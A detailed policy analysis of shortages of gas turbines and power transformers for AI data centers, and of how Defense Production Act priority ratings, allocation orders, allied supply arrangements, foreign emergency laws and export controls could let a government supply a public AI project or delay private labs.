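Waits shortened first for the small transformers that hang on utility poles, because utilities stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023 and then needed fewer. Distribution transformers in general still take about twice as long to get as they used to, but the manufacturers' association told Utility Dive that waits had improved recently, partly because a milder storm season damaged less equipment.

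By contrast, Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which sit on the ground outside large buildings, to worsen because data centers, factories and vehicle chargers all use them. T&D World reports that the firm forecasts a shortage of 9,395 units in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025. A private lab could therefore get its large transformer on time and still wait for the smaller ones.

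Boucher and colleagues forecast that the shortage of step-up transformers will shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, as factories expand and federal support for renewables declines. The forecast looks reasonable for solar and wind, but developers now plan many gas plants for data centers, and those plants will also need step-up transformers. If a large share of them are built, the shortage could last longer.

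The average wait for large substation transformers fell in the second quarter of 2025, but Schierenbeck said in January 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was not really closing. His company benefits when customers believe this and sign long agreements. But it is also spending heavily on new factories, which suggests it doesn't expect the shortage to end soon.

In Yao and Dvorkin's moderate-growth case, the country can build all the grid transformers it needs through 2030. With faster growth, it falls 14.5 percent short in 2030, and a severe trade disruption raises the gap to 25 percent. Dvorkin told Trapnell that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth, but in his paper's moderate case, only the transformers that serve data centers directly run short.

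These results depend on how much copper, steel and nickel will be available. The model does not include factory space, skilled winders or test bays, so it cannot show that today's queue will disappear before 2030. It also gives grid transformers priority when materials run short, which, according to the paper, partly explains why their shortage appears so late.

That priority rule is an example of allocation. It puts grid transformers first, then equipment for generators, and data centers and vehicle chargers last. In the fast-growth case, supply for this last group falls 79 percent short in 2029, while every grid transformer gets built. A government that applied a similar rule might therefore delay data centers more by limiting their backup power systems and smaller transformers than by limiting the large units at the substation.

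### How transformers differ from turbines as a target

Far more companies make large transformers than heavy-duty turbines. American buyers can order from Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric, Virginia Transformer and others, and most of the units they buy come from factories abroad. A government would need to influence orders at many manufacturers to delay private labs, and a lab that lost its place with one manufacturer could try another.

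RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* supports this distinction. It ranks equipment by how exposed its supply is to disruption, using measures such as supplier concentration and import volatility. Generation equipment, including gas turbines, generally ranked as more vulnerable than transmission equipment, including large power transformers. The ranking doesn't measure waiting times, but it suggests that turbine buyers have fewer alternative suppliers than transformer buyers do.

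Transformers also have more kinds of buyer. Solar farms, factories, oil fields and nearly every utility need them, so a government that pushed other customers back would soon delay repairs to the public grid. But the public project would need few units. A 1 GW campus takes an estimated six to nine large transformers, while the national shortage of step-up units exceeded 700 in 2025. Serving the public project first would barely lengthen the queue for everyone else, including private labs.

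A half-built transformer suits a new site only if that site needs the same pair of voltages and no more capacity than the unit can supply. For example, a transformer for the 500 kV line at Meta's Louisiana campus could not simply replace one for the 345 kV substation at Abilene. A reassigned unit's impedance, which limits the current during a fault, has to suit the circuit breakers around it, and its windings have to match the rest of the connection. It may weigh several hundred tons, so it has to fit the new foundation and the route to the site.

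Until engineers settle the drawings, the factory can give a production slot to almost any buyer. Until workers cut the steel, the factory can still use it and some of the components in a different transformer. Once workers have cut the core and wound the coils, the transformer suits only a site with nearly identical requirements. A government that wanted equipment quickly would therefore do best to claim slots about a year before delivery, before physical work begins.

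Two changes in the market could make it easier for a government to redirect transformers. Some developers now pay a premium for production slots before they have settled on a site, according to pv magazine, so a factory that reassigns a slot may have no design to discard. Technology companies are also increasingly willing to accept standardized transformers, Schierenbeck told McDonnell. Standard units should reach them sooner, but a government could also move one between campuses much more easily than a custom unit.

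Finally, transformers are cheap compared with the projects they can delay. If each one cost $10 million, nine would cost $90 million, or about 0.3 percent of the $31 billion that Epoch AI's estimate implies for the eight buildings at Abilene. A lab could pay double for them and add only another 0.3 percent. A gas plant big enough for the same campus would cost well over $1 billion.

Dvorkin told Tuddenham that he expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the highest premium. A priority order would stop a lab from outbidding the public project, but the lab could still outbid small utilities for the remaining slots. To hold private labs back, the government would have to allocate those slots too.

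## What can a United States priority rating or allocation order make a manufacturer do?

A priority rating can make a manufacturer deliver turbines to a public AI project before it delivers to private labs that ordered years earlier, but the manufacturer chooses which customer to delay. With an allocation order, the government could make that choice, though the President would first have to approve findings that are hard to justify for a small project.

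Priority ratings and allocation orders both draw their authority from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Priority ratings are routine. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, cites a government audit that counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or about 360,000 a year. By contrast, the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), internal order 544.1B, approved on August 5, describes any request for allocation as "an extraordinary request".

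Title III of the Act, which funds new production capacity, is separate from the power to prioritize or allocate orders. President Trump's energy determinations of April 2026 used Title III, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), so they did not move any buyer ahead of others in a manufacturer's queue.

### One turbine order, step by step

Suppose a public AI project wants two heavy-duty gas turbines, enough for a 1 GW campus, from GE Vernova's South Carolina factory in June 2029. The factory has probably already sold its slots for that year. The rules for priority ratings and allocation orders are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers.

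The project first needs a program determination, a written finding that it is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security can make this finding for programs within that department's responsibilities. The Energy Department's responsibilities include energy production, construction, distribution and use, and an under secretary or the director of its emergency-response office can also make the finding.

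The order then gets one of two ratings. The ordinary rating, DO, puts it ahead of every unrated order. The other, DX, is for programs of the highest national priority and puts it ahead of DO orders too. An order for a civilian power plant would most likely be rated DO.

A rated order must include the rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that the federal rules apply. The buyer may not ask for more turbines than it needs, or for delivery earlier than it needs them. A government therefore could not lawfully use ratings to buy up turbines just to keep them from private labs.

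#### Accepting or refusing the order

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer generally has to accept rated orders for products it normally supplies. It may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, or impose different terms. GE Vernova would have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, or 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can set a limit as short as six hours.

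A manufacturer cannot reject a rated order because its order book is full of unrated ones. GE Vernova could refuse a rated order if the project would not meet its usual terms of sale or payment. Those terms now include large down payments, so a rating would not help a public project that had no money to pay them.

The company would also have to refuse a delivery date if it could not meet it even by delaying its unrated orders, or if a new DO order would delay a DO or DX order it had already accepted. In either case, it would have to offer the earliest date it could manage. If it later fell behind, it would have to tell the project immediately, explain why and give a new date.

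#### Moving other customers back

If the factory could deliver in June 2029 without delaying other customers, it would not have to change its schedule. Otherwise, it would have to delay unrated orders, even if this meant diverting equipment that was under construction or ready to ship.

This power is probably more useful for turbines than for transformers. Two customers who order the same turbine model need much the same machine, so the factory could give the project one it had almost finished for someone else. With a custom-built transformer, the project would usually get only an earlier production slot.

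The regulations don't specify which unrated customer has to wait. GE Vernova could delay a utility, a foreign buyer or a customer whose gas pipeline was late instead of a private lab, and it might prefer to if the lab was likely to place more orders. A single rating therefore guarantees the public project an early place, possibly without delaying any private lab.

The government could increase the pressure on labs by rating other buyers' orders. If utilities, military bases and hospitals all had ratings for their power equipment, the delays would fall on the remaining unrated orders. Each rated order would still have to support an approved program, and each buyer would have to need the equipment by the date it gave. The government would also have to identify which utility orders were for private data centers, or it would give those orders priority too.

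#### Passing the rating to suppliers

GE Vernova would have to pass the rating on when it bought parts for the two turbines. A foundry making the blades would receive a rated order and would have to place rated orders for any alloy or ceramic cores it needed, and so on down the supply chain. Without this rule, GE Vernova could put the project first and still have to wait for castings.

A DO rating may help less at the foundry than at the turbine factory, because military jet engines often use blades from the same foundries and generally have ratings of their own. The public project's blades would go ahead of those for airliner engines, but often not ahead of those for fighter engines. When two accepted DO orders conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier required delivery date or, if both are due on the same day, the one it received earlier.

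Priority ratings mainly change who gets a manufacturer's existing output, because the manufacturer cannot use an ordinary rating to expand its factory. It may use the rating to buy castings that go into the project's turbines, but it needs separate permission to use it for machine tools, presses or plant construction.

The same restriction applies to private labs that sell AI services to the military. A lab with a rated military contract could not automatically use that rating to order turbines for a new data center, because the turbines would expand its facilities rather than become part of the product. It would have to request specific authority to use the rating that way.

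#### Disputes, penalties and lawsuits

If GE Vernova and the project disagreed about which date was possible, either could ask the Department of Commerce for special priorities assistance. Officials can find another supplier, settle conflicts between rated orders or direct a company to change its schedule. The Department of Energy's order requires its staff to send these requests through designated offices, which then deal with Commerce.

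A company can also ask Commerce for an exception if an order causes it hardship that others in its position do not suffer. It has to comply with the order while it waits for an answer, unless Commerce grants temporary relief.

Willfully violating a rated order is a crime, with a maximum penalty under the Act of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a company that received $29.3 billion of orders in one quarter. The threat of prison for managers and the government's power to seek a court injunction probably matter more.

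A manufacturer also has good reason to obey because section 707 of the Act bars claims for damages or penalties over any act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. A private lab whose turbine arrived late because of the public project would have little chance of collecting damages from GE Vernova. The protection would not cover delays with other causes, so the company would need records showing which orders it had to delay and why.

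Courts have been sympathetic to manufacturers in this position. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a jury award to the airline for late delivery of jets during the Vietnam War, while the manufacturer was giving priority to military work. The government had often asked for that priority informally.

The lab could sue the government instead, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) suggests it would probably lose. Omnia had a valuable contract to buy steel plate when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the year. The Court ruled that the government owed Omnia no compensation because it had taken the steel, not the contract. A lab with a contract for a future turbine would be in much the same position.

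### Can a rated order displace a slot reservation?

A rated order can almost certainly displace a slot reservation. Reservations made up more than half of GE Vernova's queue in June, so a rule protecting them would have sharply limited the effect of a rating.

The regulations define a rated order as a contract, subcontract or purchase order in support of an approved program, but they do not define a slot reservation. A lab would not protect its slot by arguing that its reservation is not an order and is therefore exempt from the rules for moving orders. If the reservation is an unrated order, the rated order goes first. If it is something less than an order, the manufacturer has even less reason to refuse the rated order, since the duty to accept rated orders has no exception for capacity promised to someone else.

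Section 707 seems to cover reservations too, because it protects any act that results from compliance, whatever kind of agreement the act breaks. Its effect on deposits is less clear. A manufacturer that permanently gave away a customer's slot would probably have to return the deposit, since a refund is not damages. If it only moved the customer to a later slot, whether it owed a refund would depend on the reservation contract.

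The public project would gain little from a reservation. A rated order needs a definite delivery date, and the manufacturer needs enough technical detail to know what to build. A project that had not chosen a site or a turbine model would struggle to provide either. The government's nearest equivalent to a slot reservation is a set-aside, an allocation order that requires the manufacturer to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received.

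### Which legal route would the government use?

An energy project can get a priority rating in three ways. They cover different goods, and the Departments of Energy and Commerce divide the work differently in each.

| Route | What the buyer can obtain | Findings and who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial resources for national defense (15 CFR part 700) | Turbines, transformers, parts and construction materials | Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines that the program promotes national defense. Commerce runs the system and lets other departments place rated orders. |
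| Energy resources for national defense (10 CFR part 217) | Energy itself, such as fuel | The program needs the same kind of determination. Energy runs the system. |
| Maximum domestic energy supply (10 CFR part 216) | Materials, equipment and services for energy projects | Energy finds that the project maximizes domestic energy supplies and that the items are critical and essential to it. Commerce finds that they are scarce and that a rating is necessary. |

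The industrial route is the most direct for a public AI project, because officials would need to make only one broad finding about the program before rating orders for both turbines and transformers. The energy-resources route could help the project get natural gas to run a turbine, but not the turbine itself. In its order, the Department of Energy warns of the "significant consequences of federal intervention into energy markets" and allows extra checks before officials rate an order for fuel.

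The third route dates from 1975, when Congress added section 101(c) to the Act in response to the energy crisis. Energy and Commerce must both make findings before anyone can use it, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2008). Energy's part of the procedure is in part 216 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Commerce looks at market conditions, including lead times for new orders, to decide whether the equipment is scarce. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, it can also consider other ways of solving the problem. Commerce should easily find gas turbines scarce, since they are sold out for most of five years. It would have more reason to question the need if the developer could use smaller turbines, connect to the grid or buy another customer's slot.

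Accounts differ on how much of this authority an executive order of March 2026 gave the Energy Secretary. A Department of Energy (DOE) order approved five months later still describes the authority as "split between DOE and the Department of Commerce", and makes a DOE office responsible for working with Commerce to secure the necessary findings. The Energy Secretary therefore most likely still can't give a turbine purchase a priority rating by this route without Commerce, although DOE can start the process and decide which projects to support.

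A private developer can use the third route too, because anyone with an energy project can ask the Department of Energy for help getting scarce equipment, and a power plant for a private data center is an energy project. If the government approved such requests freely, the labs it wanted to delay might get priority ratings themselves.

### Would a public AI project qualify?

The power plant would qualify for a national-defense rating more easily than the AI project, because the Act's definition of national defense includes "military and energy production or construction". The definition also covers homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. A gas plant and its substation are energy construction whether they supply a weapons laboratory, a town or a data center.

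The AI project would have a strong case for a priority rating if the military ran it or planned to use its systems, and a weaker one if it were a civilian project to develop AI for science or public services. Officials could argue that the project was directly related to homeland security or infrastructure protection, but they probably would not need to, because they could rate the turbines as part of an energy program and leave computing out of the determination. Chips and servers would need a separate justification.

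If allied governments ran the project together, the definition would also cover some equipment for power plants abroad, because it includes military and critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign nations.

Both critics and supporters of government intervention have noticed how broadly the Defense Production Act defines national defense. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber 2026), the environmental lawyer Dan Farber describes the Act as a wartime law that seems to provide for heavy-handed economic control. Neither piece gives a private lab much reason to expect a court to read the Act narrowly.

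The government's case would be weaker under the third route, which requires the project to maximize domestic energy supplies. A new power plant adds generating capacity, and the statute specifically covers building energy facilities. But if GE Vernova took the turbines from a utility's plant, the country would gain one plant by delaying another. The total energy supply would rise only if the public project could start using the turbines sooner. A plant that served one AI campus would also leave no extra electricity for other users.

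Commerce could more reasonably support a rating if the displaced customer was not ready to use its turbine.

The government's stated purpose matters under every route. The basic test is what the defense or energy program needs, so getting two turbines for the public project by 2029 fits the rules well, but keeping turbines from private labs does not. Officials might argue that slowing unsafe private AI would protect critical infrastructure. That argument would stretch the definition much further than a rating for a power plant would, and a lab would have a better chance of challenging it in court.

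### What could an allocation order do?

An allocation order lets the government control how a manufacturer distributes its output. The Department of Commerce set out the current procedures in BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The regulations allow three kinds of order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or factory capacity for future rated orders. GE Vernova might have to hold 2 GW of its 2029 output for public projects.
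- A directive makes a company take a particular action or stop one. It could require GE Vernova to stop work on turbines for a private data center, or to divert them to a public project.
- An allotment limits how much of a product may go to a particular use. It could limit data centers to 10 percent of a year's turbine output.

An allotment would restrict private labs the most. The public project would not have to buy the turbines, and the manufacturer could not protect its preferred data-center customers by delaying utilities instead. A company must accept an allocation order, which overrides any conflicting rated orders.

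#### The statutory findings

The Act sets a higher bar for using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The President must first find that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without a "significant dislocation" of the civilian market that would cause "appreciable hardship". The Act defines materials broadly enough to include manufactured products such as turbines.

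The statute requires these findings only when the president seeks to control general distribution. The Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on every use of Title I, which would make ordinary ratings much harder to issue. Past practice supports the narrower reading, since presidents could hardly have made separate findings about the civilian market for each of 360,000 ratings a year.

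For turbines and transformers, the Secretary of Commerce would make the findings, and the President would have to approve them. Scarcity would again be easy to show. The other finding would depend on the size of the public project. A 1 GW campus needs about a twentieth of what GE Vernova plans to ship in a year, so officials could supply it through ordinary ratings without much disruption to the civilian market. A 10 GW program would need about half, and officials could argue much more plausibly that it required an allocation system.

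A small public project would do little for a government that mainly wants to delay private labs. It would leave the labs plenty of turbines, and its small needs would give the government little legal basis for restricting sales to other buyers.

The regulations also bar Commerce from allocating a product unless ratings cannot meet defense needs or using them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. Commerce has to prepare a plan that covers the quantities, the duration, the effect on the civilian market and ways to reduce the damage. It also has to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, so it could not make GE Vernova give up a disproportionate share of its civilian business while sparing its competitors.

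A future administration could rewrite those regulations but would need Congress to change the statutory findings. The Department of Energy's order is even easier to change. It binds the department's own staff and contractors and requires senior leaders to take part in any allocation request, but it does not limit the President's powers under the Act.

#### Allocating turbines to protect the grid

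Section 101(c) also authorizes both ratings and allocation orders to maximize domestic energy supplies, but it requires different findings. The government must find that the equipment is scarce, critical and essential to an energy purpose, and that this purpose cannot reasonably be achieved without using the authority. Section 101(c) applies regardless of the rest of the Act, so the government could probably use it without finding hardship in the civilian market.

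If power shortages threatened homes and factories, a government could argue that utilities needed turbines more urgently than data centers, and reserve production slots for the public grid. It might find this more useful than claiming priority for its own AI project. Private labs would face a delay even if the public AI project took very few turbines.

Data center developers would probably respond by buying more of their power from utilities. Entergy's ten combined-cycle units for Meta's Louisiana campus, for example, would count as utility equipment. To close this gap, officials would have to distinguish turbines for general demand from turbines for a particular data center, which can be difficult once both feed the same grid. Developers would also argue that power plants beside their data centers help other users by leaving more capacity on the grid.

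A government could still use the energy argument as a pretext for holding back private AI. But it would have to explain why turbines for data centers do less for domestic energy supply than turbines for utilities, and that explanation would look weak if the government exempted the public AI project.

### When do these powers expire?

The power to issue new ratings and allocation orders under the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The Act was set to expire on September 30, but Congress extended it in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, a stopgap funding law. Section 2004 of that law changes only the expiry date of the Defense Production Act (Congressional Record, 2026).

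The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Those margins mostly reflect support for keeping the government open, so they are weak evidence of what Congress thinks about the Act itself.

Another short extension of the Act looks likely. In Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight said Congress could pass full-year funding laws, another stopgap into early 2027 or a mixture of the two. As the deadline approached, Congress still had not settled its spending totals, and the White House had already requested exemptions for the next stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The obvious way to extend the Act again would be through a funding bill, but that would also expose the Act to budget disputes unrelated to turbines.

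Congress let most of the Defense Production Act expire on September 30, 2025, then revived it in November with a new expiry date of January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

#### H.R. 7688

The main proposal for a longer extension is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. It would keep the Defense Production Act in force until September 30, 2031, but the President could use priority ratings only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared.

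The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on April 15, 2026. By August 13, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, and the September extension included none of the House bill's changes to Title I. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The emergency requirement would make a rating for a public AI project harder to justify, but perhaps not by much. A President can declare a national emergency without a vote in Congress, and Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. A public project that relied on such a declaration would still have to show that its turbines helped address the emergency, which would be fairly easy for a plant that supplied the public grid but harder for one that supplied only an AI campus.

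#### What happens to existing orders if the Act lapses?

A lapse would stop agencies from issuing new rated contracts or adding ratings to existing ones, but it would not release GE Vernova from a rated order it had already accepted. Haynes Boone explains that the Act explicitly preserves obligations the government entered into before the expiry date and that section 707 does not expire, so the company would keep its protection from claims by displaced customers.

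The firm also thinks agencies could arguably place new rated orders under an umbrella contract that was rated before the lapse. Such a contract lets the government order more units later on agreed terms. A government worried that Congress might let the Act lapse could therefore sign one rated contract for several years of turbines and order them as its sites became ready. If it signed only after the lapse, its orders would have no priority over those of other customers.

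## Which governments can give orders to the factories?

The United States can compel any factory on its territory, whoever owns it. Those factories probably make between a third and a half of the three big manufacturers' gas turbines, but only about a fifth of the large transformers that American buyers need. Most of the other turbines come from Germany, Japan, France and Sweden, whose governments have much weaker powers over civilian orders in peacetime.

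### Where the factories are

GE Vernova's largest gas turbine factory is in Greenville, South Carolina, according to Energy Connects' *GE Vernova’s H-Class gas turbine fleet completes 3 million operating hours*. The company also makes steam and gas equipment in Belfort, France, according to Industrial Sector Insights' *GE Vernova*. Siemens Energy builds its large turbines in Berlin and many of its mid-sized ones in Finspång, Sweden. Mitsubishi's main factory is in Takasago, Japan, and NS Energy reported that it also ships its advanced JAC turbines from Savannah, Georgia.

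| Maker | Turbine assembly | Hot-section parts |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Greenville and Belfort | Combustion parts in Greenville |
| Siemens Energy | Berlin and Finspång, with Charlotte, North Carolina, to follow | Blades and vanes in Berlin and Tampa, Florida |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Takasago and Savannah | Takasago and Savannah |

The US government will have no Siemens Energy assembly line for large turbines to command until the company's Charlotte factory resumes production. Siemens Energy stopped making turbines there in 2020, when demand was low. In February 2026, it said the factory would start shipping them again in two to three years, according to Trade and Industry Development's *Siemens Energy to Invest $421 Million Throughout N.C* (2026). Fox Business' *Siemens Energy investing $1B, creating highly skilled jobs in US* reported that the American expansion would raise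 the company's capacity for large turbines by roughly 20 percent. The company now makes about 35 a year, so that would add about seven, or 1.8 GW a year if all were the 260 MW machine that will be Charlotte's main model.

None of the three companies publishes its output by factory, so any national share is an estimate. GE Vernova now produces about 20 GW a year, and Siemens Energy expected to ship 15 to 16 GW in its 2026 financial year, according to Power Magazine. Mitsubishi booked 4 GW of large turbines in the spring quarter of 2026 while its backlog rose by 2 GW, so it shipped about 2 GW, or 8 GW a year at that pace. Together, the three make about 44 GW a year.

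If GE Vernova builds 60 to 80 percent of its turbines in the United States, and Mitsubishi builds 25 to 50 percent of its turbines there, American factories make 14 to 20 GW of turbines a year. Production in Berlin is probably about 10 GW a year, assuming the 35 large turbines built there annually average 300 MW each.

A government also needs the right model of turbine. North American grids run at 60 hertz and European grids at 50, while Japan uses both. A large turbine usually drives its generator directly, so it has to spin at 3,600 revolutions a minute for a 60-hertz grid and 3,000 for a 50-hertz one. A government therefore can't simply send a large turbine built for a European grid to Texas. Smaller turbines often have a gearbox and can serve either kind of grid.

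Transformer factories are more scattered. The United States imports 80 percent of its power transformers, and South Korea, Mexico, Canada and several European countries provide much of that supply. In South Korea, HD Hyundai Electric builds transformers in Ulsan and Hyosung Heavy Industries builds them in Changwon. HD Hyundai Electric also has a factory in Alabama, and Hyosung has one in Tennessee. The new plants in North Carolina and Virginia will bring more production under American law from 2027.

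### How far does an American rating reach?

A priority rating binds companies only inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) states that the Defense Production Act and its rating rules have no legal authority abroad. Mitsubishi's factory in Savannah would therefore have to accept a rated order even though its owner is Japanese, while GE Vernova's French factory would not have to, even though its parent is a Delaware corporation.

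American officials could still press GE Vernova to build some of a public project's turbines in Belfort. But the French business would have to honor its existing contracts under whatever law governs them, and a foreign court might not accept section 707, the American protection from damages claims, as a defense. GE Vernova would therefore have good reason to build turbines for rated orders in Greenville instead.

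The rating would also not bind the company's foreign suppliers. GE Vernova spends about $20 billion a year on materials and components from more than 100 countries, according to its *2025 Form 10-K*. A Japanese forge making the rotor could decline to put the public project first, while an American foundry making the blades could not.

Imported transformers raise a similar problem. If HD Hyundai Electric's American subsidiary accepted a rated order for a transformer built in Ulsan, it would have to give that project first claim on the units it controlled in the United States, but it could not make its Korean parent change the factory's schedule. The US government would have most control once a suitable transformer had arrived in the country, but a custom unit would probably fit only the site it was built for.

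Ratings can still delay foreign factories indirectly. Two of the main suppliers of cast turbine blades, Precision Castparts and Howmet Aerospace, are American companies with foundries in the United States. If one of those foundries had to fill rated orders for GE Vernova first, blades that the factories in Berlin or Takasago had ordered without a rating could arrive late. The American government could therefore reduce what those factories ship to private labs, even though it would not control them.

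### What do the arrangements with allies require?

The United States has security-of-supply arrangements with 18 countries, under which each side can ask the other's companies to prioritize its defense orders. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, lists Germany, Japan, South Korea, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom among them. Canada has a similar memorandum with the Department of Commerce. The list does not include France, where gas turbines are built at Belfort, or Mexico, a major source of transformers for the United States.

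The arrangements are not binding. A partner government may set up a code of conduct under which companies promise to make every reasonable effort to help, but joining is voluntary. The Department of War lists codes for Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but none for Germany, Japan or South Korea. If a company has not joined a code, American officials can ask the defense ministry of its country to request that it join or otherwise give the order priority.

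Partner countries may get more from these arrangements than they give. In announcing its agreement with Estonia, the Department of Defense offered to support Estonian orders through the American rating system, which suppliers must follow, while Estonian companies would prioritize American orders voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service warned that a foreign company could benefit from access to American suppliers and later fail to meet an American request.

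Being on the list also creates no new obligation under the American rules. Visual Compliance's *Update to List of Countries* (2015) records that a 2015 notice adding Spain called the listing "purely informational".

The arrangements cover purchases for American defense needs, so a civilian AI project would probably also need the Department of War as its customer or sponsor. Siemens Energy might agree to move up two turbines for a military data center as a favor to an important customer. It would have much less reason to disrupt its schedule to supply 10 GW of turbines to a project that competes with its private customers.

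### What can other governments order?

#### The European Union

The European Union has a version of the priority rating, but companies can refuse it. It is part of *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747*, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026. The original proposal would have authorized the European Commission to instruct companies, but lawmakers changed it significantly after sharp criticism, according to *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, an article in the Common Market Law Review.

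Before the Commission can make a priority-rated request, the following have to happen:

1. An exceptional, unexpected and sudden crisis severely disrupts free movement within the EU, or disrupts supply chains in a way that leads or is likely to lead member states to respond differently.
2. The Council, which represents the member states, activates emergency mode and lists the goods that the crisis makes essential. It can do this for up to six months at a time.
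3. The Commission shows that those goods are in severe and persistent shortage, that other measures would not be enough, and that priority is indispensable for vital social functions or economic activities.

The company can still refuse. If it accepts, the request overrides its earlier obligations for those goods, and the price has to reflect what it gives up by delaying other work. A company that then deliberately fails to deliver can be fined at most €100,000. That is a tiny fraction of the price of a turbine, so the Commission would mostly have to rely on companies' goodwill.

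The regulation also gives companies narrower legal protection than they get in the United States, because it covers only claims under contracts governed by the law of a member state. If Siemens Energy delayed a delivery to an American lab whose contract was governed by New York law, the lab might still be able to sue for damages.

The regulation excludes electricity, fuels, semiconductors and defense products, but not gas turbines or transformers as such. The larger obstacle is that its emergency powers require a sudden crisis. The turbine shortage built up over several years, and missing an AI development target would not qualify. A major blackout or an attack on the grid would be a stronger case for using the powers, but it would support giving turbines to the grid rather than to an AI project.

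#### Germany, Japan and South Korea

Germany's Economic Security Act of 1965 allows the federal government to regulate the production and delivery of industrial goods for defense. The government can generally use these powers only if the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, declares a state of tension or defense or specifically approves their use. A separate energy security law covers energy and allows the state to take control of energy companies, but it was not designed to reprioritize a turbine factory's orders.

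Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 relies mainly on subsidies and stockpiles. An older law, from the 1973 oil crisis, is closer to the American one. It allows ministers to instruct companies to produce or sell designated goods when prices surge abnormally, and the government can ration those goods in a severe and lasting shortage. The law covers goods important to the national economy, so turbines could conceivably qualify, but it was meant for emergencies in household and industrial supply, and using it to help one AI project would be a considerable stretch.

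South Korea's Price Stabilization Act gives the government a more direct way to influence transformer supply. In a shortage with sharply rising prices, it can issue orders on production, shipments and exports for up to five months. Five months is long enough to redirect finished transformers, but much shorter than the two or three years most buyers wait for delivery. An order would require a threat to the wider economy, and a shortage at American data centers would be unlikely to count as one.

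A 2023 French law allows the state to make military suppliers fill defense orders before other work. This could help a French military project more than a civilian one.

All these governments also have informal influence, because they finance exports and buy from the same companies. In 2023, the German government backed €7.5 billion of guarantees for Siemens Energy when the company needed support for its order book. Asking executives for help might therefore be enough to get a few turbines. Larger diversions would probably need a new law, since a company would want protection against claims from customers whose orders were delayed.

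### Would export controls keep equipment at home?

Export controls can stop a turbine from leaving the country, but they don't determine who gets it at home. If the United States banned turbine exports from Greenville, some of the output meant for foreign customers would become available to American private labs. The ban could shorten the labs' wait unless the government also rated or allocated the freed slots.

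Export controls would be more useful against labs that tried to move abroad. A company that lost its turbine for a campus in Texas might build in the Gulf or Southeast Asia instead, and an export license requirement could block shipments of American equipment there. American rules can also block sales of some foreign-made products that contain controlled American parts or technology, but they can't make a factory in Berlin or Takasago deliver a turbine to a public project.

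The European Union's emergency regulation preserves an older power to restrict exports from the bloc when essential goods are scarce. During a declared emergency, however, member states may not ban exports of crisis-relevant goods to one another, so Germany could not use the emergency to block turbine exports to France.

A European export restriction could hurt American labs considerably. Siemens Energy's Christian Bruch estimated that the United States would account for about half of the world market for turbines above 10 MW, according to Power Magazine. Siemens's Berlin factory has long depended on exports. More than 90 percent of its output had gone abroad by the time it shipped its 1,000th turbine, according to FluxEnergie's *Siemens celebrates 1,000 gas turbines from Berlin*.

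Keeping those turbines in Europe would not immediately help a European AI project, because those built for America run at the wrong frequency. The factory would first have to switch production to 50-hertz models. The United States could also retaliate by withholding blade castings. World Trade Organization rules permit temporary export restrictions to relieve critical shortages of essential products, but other countries could challenge a ban whose real purpose was to slow their AI companies.

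### How much could each group of governments control?

The table compares three possible public AI projects. For turbines, it uses the estimates above to show how much of the three big makers' output comes from factories in each group.

The transformer shares refer to large transformers sold in the United States. They are based on the illustrative assumptions that Germany and Japan together supply a tenth of American imports and that the European Union and Japan together supply a third.

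| Group | Turbine output on its territory | Large transformers for American buyers | Current power over civilian orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 32–46 percent | 20 percent | Binding ratings |
| United States, Germany and Japan | 69–78 percent | 28 percent | Binding ratings at American plants only |
| European Union and Japan, without the United States | 54–68 percent | 27 percent | Mostly voluntary in peacetime |

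Acting alone, the United States could easily supply its own project from Greenville. Delaying private labs would be harder, because more than half of the three makers' turbines and four-fifths of large transformers come from factories it can't give orders to. Labs would compete with every other displaced American customer for that foreign output.

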